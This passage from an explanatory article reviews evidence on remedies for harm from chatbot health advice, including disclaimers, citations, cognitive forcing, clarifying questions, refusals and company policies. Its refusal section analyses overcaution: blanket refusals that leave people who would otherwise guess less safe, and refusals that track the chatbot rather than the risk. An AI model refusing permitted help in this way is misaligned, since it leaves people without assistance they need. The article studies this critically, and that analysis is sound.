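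The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also reached the models through programming interfaces, so it couldn't count warnings that a consumer app displays around the chat. For medical images, the team reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, because a simple average of the four models from that year is about 10%. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, added disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images.

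Some other counts are much higher. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports that GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found none in the answers of its November 2024 version about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found that the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in its answers to every written question about back pain but to none of those with images. The rate depends a lot on the type of question, so 0.97% doesn't describe chatbots in general.

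Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement about what the model is. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse, and the advice was more urgent for more urgent cases. But three of the models usually recommended a professional for minor problems too, and people can easily learn to ignore advice that nearly everyone gets.

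Disclaimers would help more if they appeared mainly on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so users could not have relied on the disclaimers to identify dangerous answers.

#### Do people act on them?

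Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After each student chose a diagnosis, the researchers showed them an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. Some students also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

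This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students moved only about half as far towards the advice as people usually do in such experiments, so they had little trust for the warning to reduce. Lay people, who accept much more of what a chatbot tells them, might react differently to it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other remedies on the general public. About 400 Americans answered logic questions from the entrance exam for US law schools, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made half the advice wrong. The table covers only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

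| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 58% |

The disclaimer, which reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, was the only one of the three remedies that clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. It didn't clearly do so in a second task, in which people estimated how many objects were in a photograph. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and it would probably have less effect after hundreds of readings. None of the remedies clearly raised the share of correct final answers.

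*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. This is weak evidence, because the participants only imagined having the symptoms and the conversations with and without disclaimers also differed in other ways.

Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews experiments of this kind, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. It also cites research in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. For the man with the heart tablet, such a warning might be "This assistant often misses interactions with herbal products." A company can write this only if it knows where its product fails and is willing to admit it.

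### Showing uncertainty

Highlighting is meant to direct people's attention to the doubtful parts of an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* coloured the words the model had given a low probability. This is an imperfect sign of factual uncertainty, because a word can also get a low probability when a synonym would fit equally well, as with "begin" and "start".

Highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often. It seems to have made them follow right advice less often too, although the drop from 66% to 52% could be due to chance. If the drop is real, highlighting is a poor trade for an accurate chatbot. Suppose a user disagrees with a chatbot 100 times, and the chatbot is right 90 of those times. At the rates in the table, highlighting stops the user from following about two wrong answers and makes them reject about 13 more right ones. Highlighting is then worthwhile only if following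 a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a similar loss of trust in a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults saw AI-written search results. Highlighting lowered their trust whether it marked only doubtful passages or confident ones as well. Expressing confidence in words may work better than using colours. The review of experiments cites research in which matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

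### Citing sources

Links to sources make an answer easier to check. For example, a customer can open the linked page and read the rule on bereavement fares instead of searching for it. But links also make an answer look well researched, even to people who never open them.

In Li and Aral's experiment, broken or invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached either relevant citations or ones taken at random from other people's questions. Even the random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check.

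Those experiments measured trust, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also measured whether people reached the right answer. Its 308 participants answered eight factual yes-or-no questions with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
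| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

With nothing added, people accepted the assistant's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers matched what people already believed.

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. But when the answer was wrong, more than two thirds of the people who had sources still accepted it, and only about 28% opened a link. People who had sources were also more confident in their final answer in these cases, averaging 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9 for people who had neither sources nor an explanation. Someone who accepts a wrong answer with three links beneath it may therefore be harder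 to correct later.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the mistake. A link to an unrelated page is just as reassuring but doesn't give users that chance. Deployers can reduce this risk by having software check that each page exists and supports the sentence it is cited for before the user sees the link.

### Making people think first

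Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that people have to think before they accept its advice. For example, users might see the product's answer only after they give their own, after a 30-second wait, or when they ask for it.

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, asked people to make decisions about nutrition with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites the same research for the finding that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to overrely on AI, so cognitive forcing may be less effective for the people who are more prone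 to overreliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested advice that implied the answer without stating it, which was the closest thing in the study to cognitive forcing. In the estimation task, people had to do the final calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People took nearly twice as long over this advice as over plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

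Asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, but it is evidently not enough to keep them from following bad advice. Everyone in that experiment had to answer first, yet with plain advice they still followed 56% of the wrong suggestions on the logic questions.

Small delays add up when millions of people use a product. Suppose people ask a chatbot 200 million health questions a week, leading to 400 serious injuries. A ten-second pause on every question would take about 556,000 hours of users' time a week. If it prevented a third of the injuries, that would be about 4,200 hours per injury prevented, or $83,000 at $20 an hour. That seems a fair price for preventing a serious injury, but the figure leaves out the good advice people would reject and the users who would switch to a chatbot without the pause. A company could reduce these losses by adding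 the pause only to risky questions, such as those about doses, provided its software can recognise them.

### Changing how the model behaves

#### Asking for missing facts

When a chatbot asks for the facts it needs, the user only has to reply. In a trial by Breda and colleagues, such questions made diagnoses more accurate, and Hua and colleagues showed that a deployer can get a chatbot to ask them by giving it a short instruction.

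Models differ in how often they ask for more information and how many questions they ask. In the study of hip X-rays, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for more clinical information in 98% of its responses, compared with about 61% for Claude and GPT-4o. Gemini asked about one question per response, while GPT-4o averaged three. Asking too many questions can discourage users. For example, a frightened parent may be willing to answer one question but give up when faced with three.

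#### Urging care in emergencies

Reis and colleagues' results show that models adjust their advice to the urgency of a case, and more recent tests of ChatGPT-5.5 found few dangerous underestimates. But the model has to recognise the emergency from the user's words. In the Oxford trial, two people got opposite advice about the same brain haemorrhage, and only the one sent to hospital had mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had", according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A deployer could make the chatbot ask everyone with a headache whether it came on suddenly and whether it is the worst they have had, as a telephone nurse might.

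#### Correcting a false premise

Researchers at Mount Sinai wrote 300 medical queries, each with one invented detail, such as a disease that doesn't exist. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports that one chatbot described the fictitious Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*, the researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, warning the model that some of the information might be inaccurate. One of the researchers said this cut the errors "dramatically".

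Warning the model may be more effective than warning the user, because the model processes the warning every time. But people rarely invent diseases and more often have plausible mistaken beliefs, like the tenant who thought her landlord had ten days to return her deposit, which may be harder for a model to catch. The warning could also make a model question true statements, so a developer should count how often that happens before using it.

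#### Refusing to answer

A refusal stops the chatbot from giving a wrong answer, but the user still has the problem they asked about, and whether they end up safer depends on what they do next.

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can combine two medicines, and the chatbot would give 2% of them a wrong answer. If it answers, 20 people act on a mistake. If it refuses, some ask a pharmacist, who is wrong 0.5% of the time, and the rest guess and are wrong 15% of the time. If everyone asks a pharmacist, refusing cuts the mistakes from 20 to 5. If 300 people guess instead, there are about 49 mistakes. In this example, refusing makes people less safe on average if more than about 10% of them would guess.

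These rates are invented, but if the reasoning holds, blanket refusals do the most harm at night, in remote places and among people who can't afford professional help. A chatbot that refuses only when it is unsure would do better, since it would still answer the questions it gets right. It could also give a partial answer, such as what kind of interaction to look for on the leaflet and where to find an open pharmacy.

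Current refusals don't seem very well targeted. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies, and refusals depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the health complaint. The researchers often got around the refusals, so refusals of this kind mostly stop people who don't persist.

### Company rules

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised on 29 October 2025, prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Many people on social media took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health and law. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that this wasn't true and that the model's behaviour hadn't changed. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which encourages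 people to ask about their own health.

Under the version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 15 September 2025, a business that uses Claude to give consumers medical or legal advice must have a qualified professional review the advice before it reaches them, and must disclose that it used AI. The revision clarified that these requirements apply to services for consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

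Professional review would catch many errors if businesses complied, but chatbots would lose much of their low cost and round-the-clock availability. The rules do little for someone who asks a general assistant about a medication, because no professional is involved and few users read the policy. Their effect is also hard to measure, because companies tend to change their models, products and policies at around the same time.

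### Teaching people about AI

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. The survey described everyday uses of a fictional chatbot, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a guest with an allergy. Half of the descriptions included something going wrong. For the other half, participants had to suggest what might go wrong.

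Of the participants who had to suggest a problem themselves, 26.7% mentioned hallucination and 27.8% mentioned poor-quality output. They rarely mentioned problems that arise earlier, such as how a developer collects training data or whether it explains a model's limits, even though the researchers had based some of the survey's situations on these problems. This makes sense, because users can see made-up facts in a model's output but can't see its training data. About 93% of the participants used generative AI, a far higher share than in the general population, so the survey probably overstates how many Americans know about hallucination.

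Users can check a dose without knowing much about training data. The more important question is whether people act differently when they know chatbots make things up. One participant had asked AI for recipes but wouldn't when cooking for a guest with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be fatal. People may therefore be careful when they can see the danger, but the man with the heart tablet couldn't see it.

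*The Decision to Verify* (2026) looked at what people did when a chatbot's first answer was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to reach the right answer, while those with more digital literacy were more likely to. When the chatbot was right, people who trusted chatbots more did better. These are correlations, so they don't show that a course in digital literacy would help. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people who rated their own health literacy highly trusted the advice about as much as everyone else.

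Training can also backfire. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to mislead them. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short training session. The session taught consultants how to use GPT-4 well and may have made them more confident in it.

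A better course might let people see the tool fail. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied much less on an assistant that was always wrong if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A school or employer could copy this by having people check a chatbot's answers to questions in their own field. But the lesson might not apply to a newer model with different weaknesses.

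### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they make people safer. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| Remedy | Evidence | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks for missing facts | Large randomised trial with real symptoms, which measured diagnosis and not recovery | Answering a few questions |
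| Links to real, relevant sources | Randomised experiment with a modest gain in accuracy | Opening and reading the links |
| Cognitive forcing | Randomised experiments with less overreliance, but sometimes more rejection of good advice | High, and people dislike it |
| Warnings about specific weaknesses | Promising results, but few studies | Reading, then checking |
| Telling the model to expect false information | Tests on models, without users | None |
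| Highlighting uncertain words | Randomised experiments in which it lowered reliance or trust, with no clear gain in accuracy | Interpreting the colours |
| General warnings | Randomised experiments with little or mixed effect | Reading, then checking |
| General training in AI | Mostly correlations, and one trial in which trained people did worse | High |
| Refusals and company rules | Little evidence about what happens to users | None, but some lose help they need |

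Remedies that require little effort from users also protect people who are ill, tired or in a hurry. Agents can have similar safeguards, such as sending deleted files to a recycle bin by default. Remedies that depend on effort lose most of their effect when people skip the work, as most did with the links.

A general warning would have protected the man with the heart tablet only if he had read it late in the evening, taken it seriously and found a pharmacist. If the assistant had instead asked which tablet he took, what the dose was and what else he was taking, he could have answered in one line. His answer would have made safe advice more likely but not certain, because the model could still have failed to identify the interaction.
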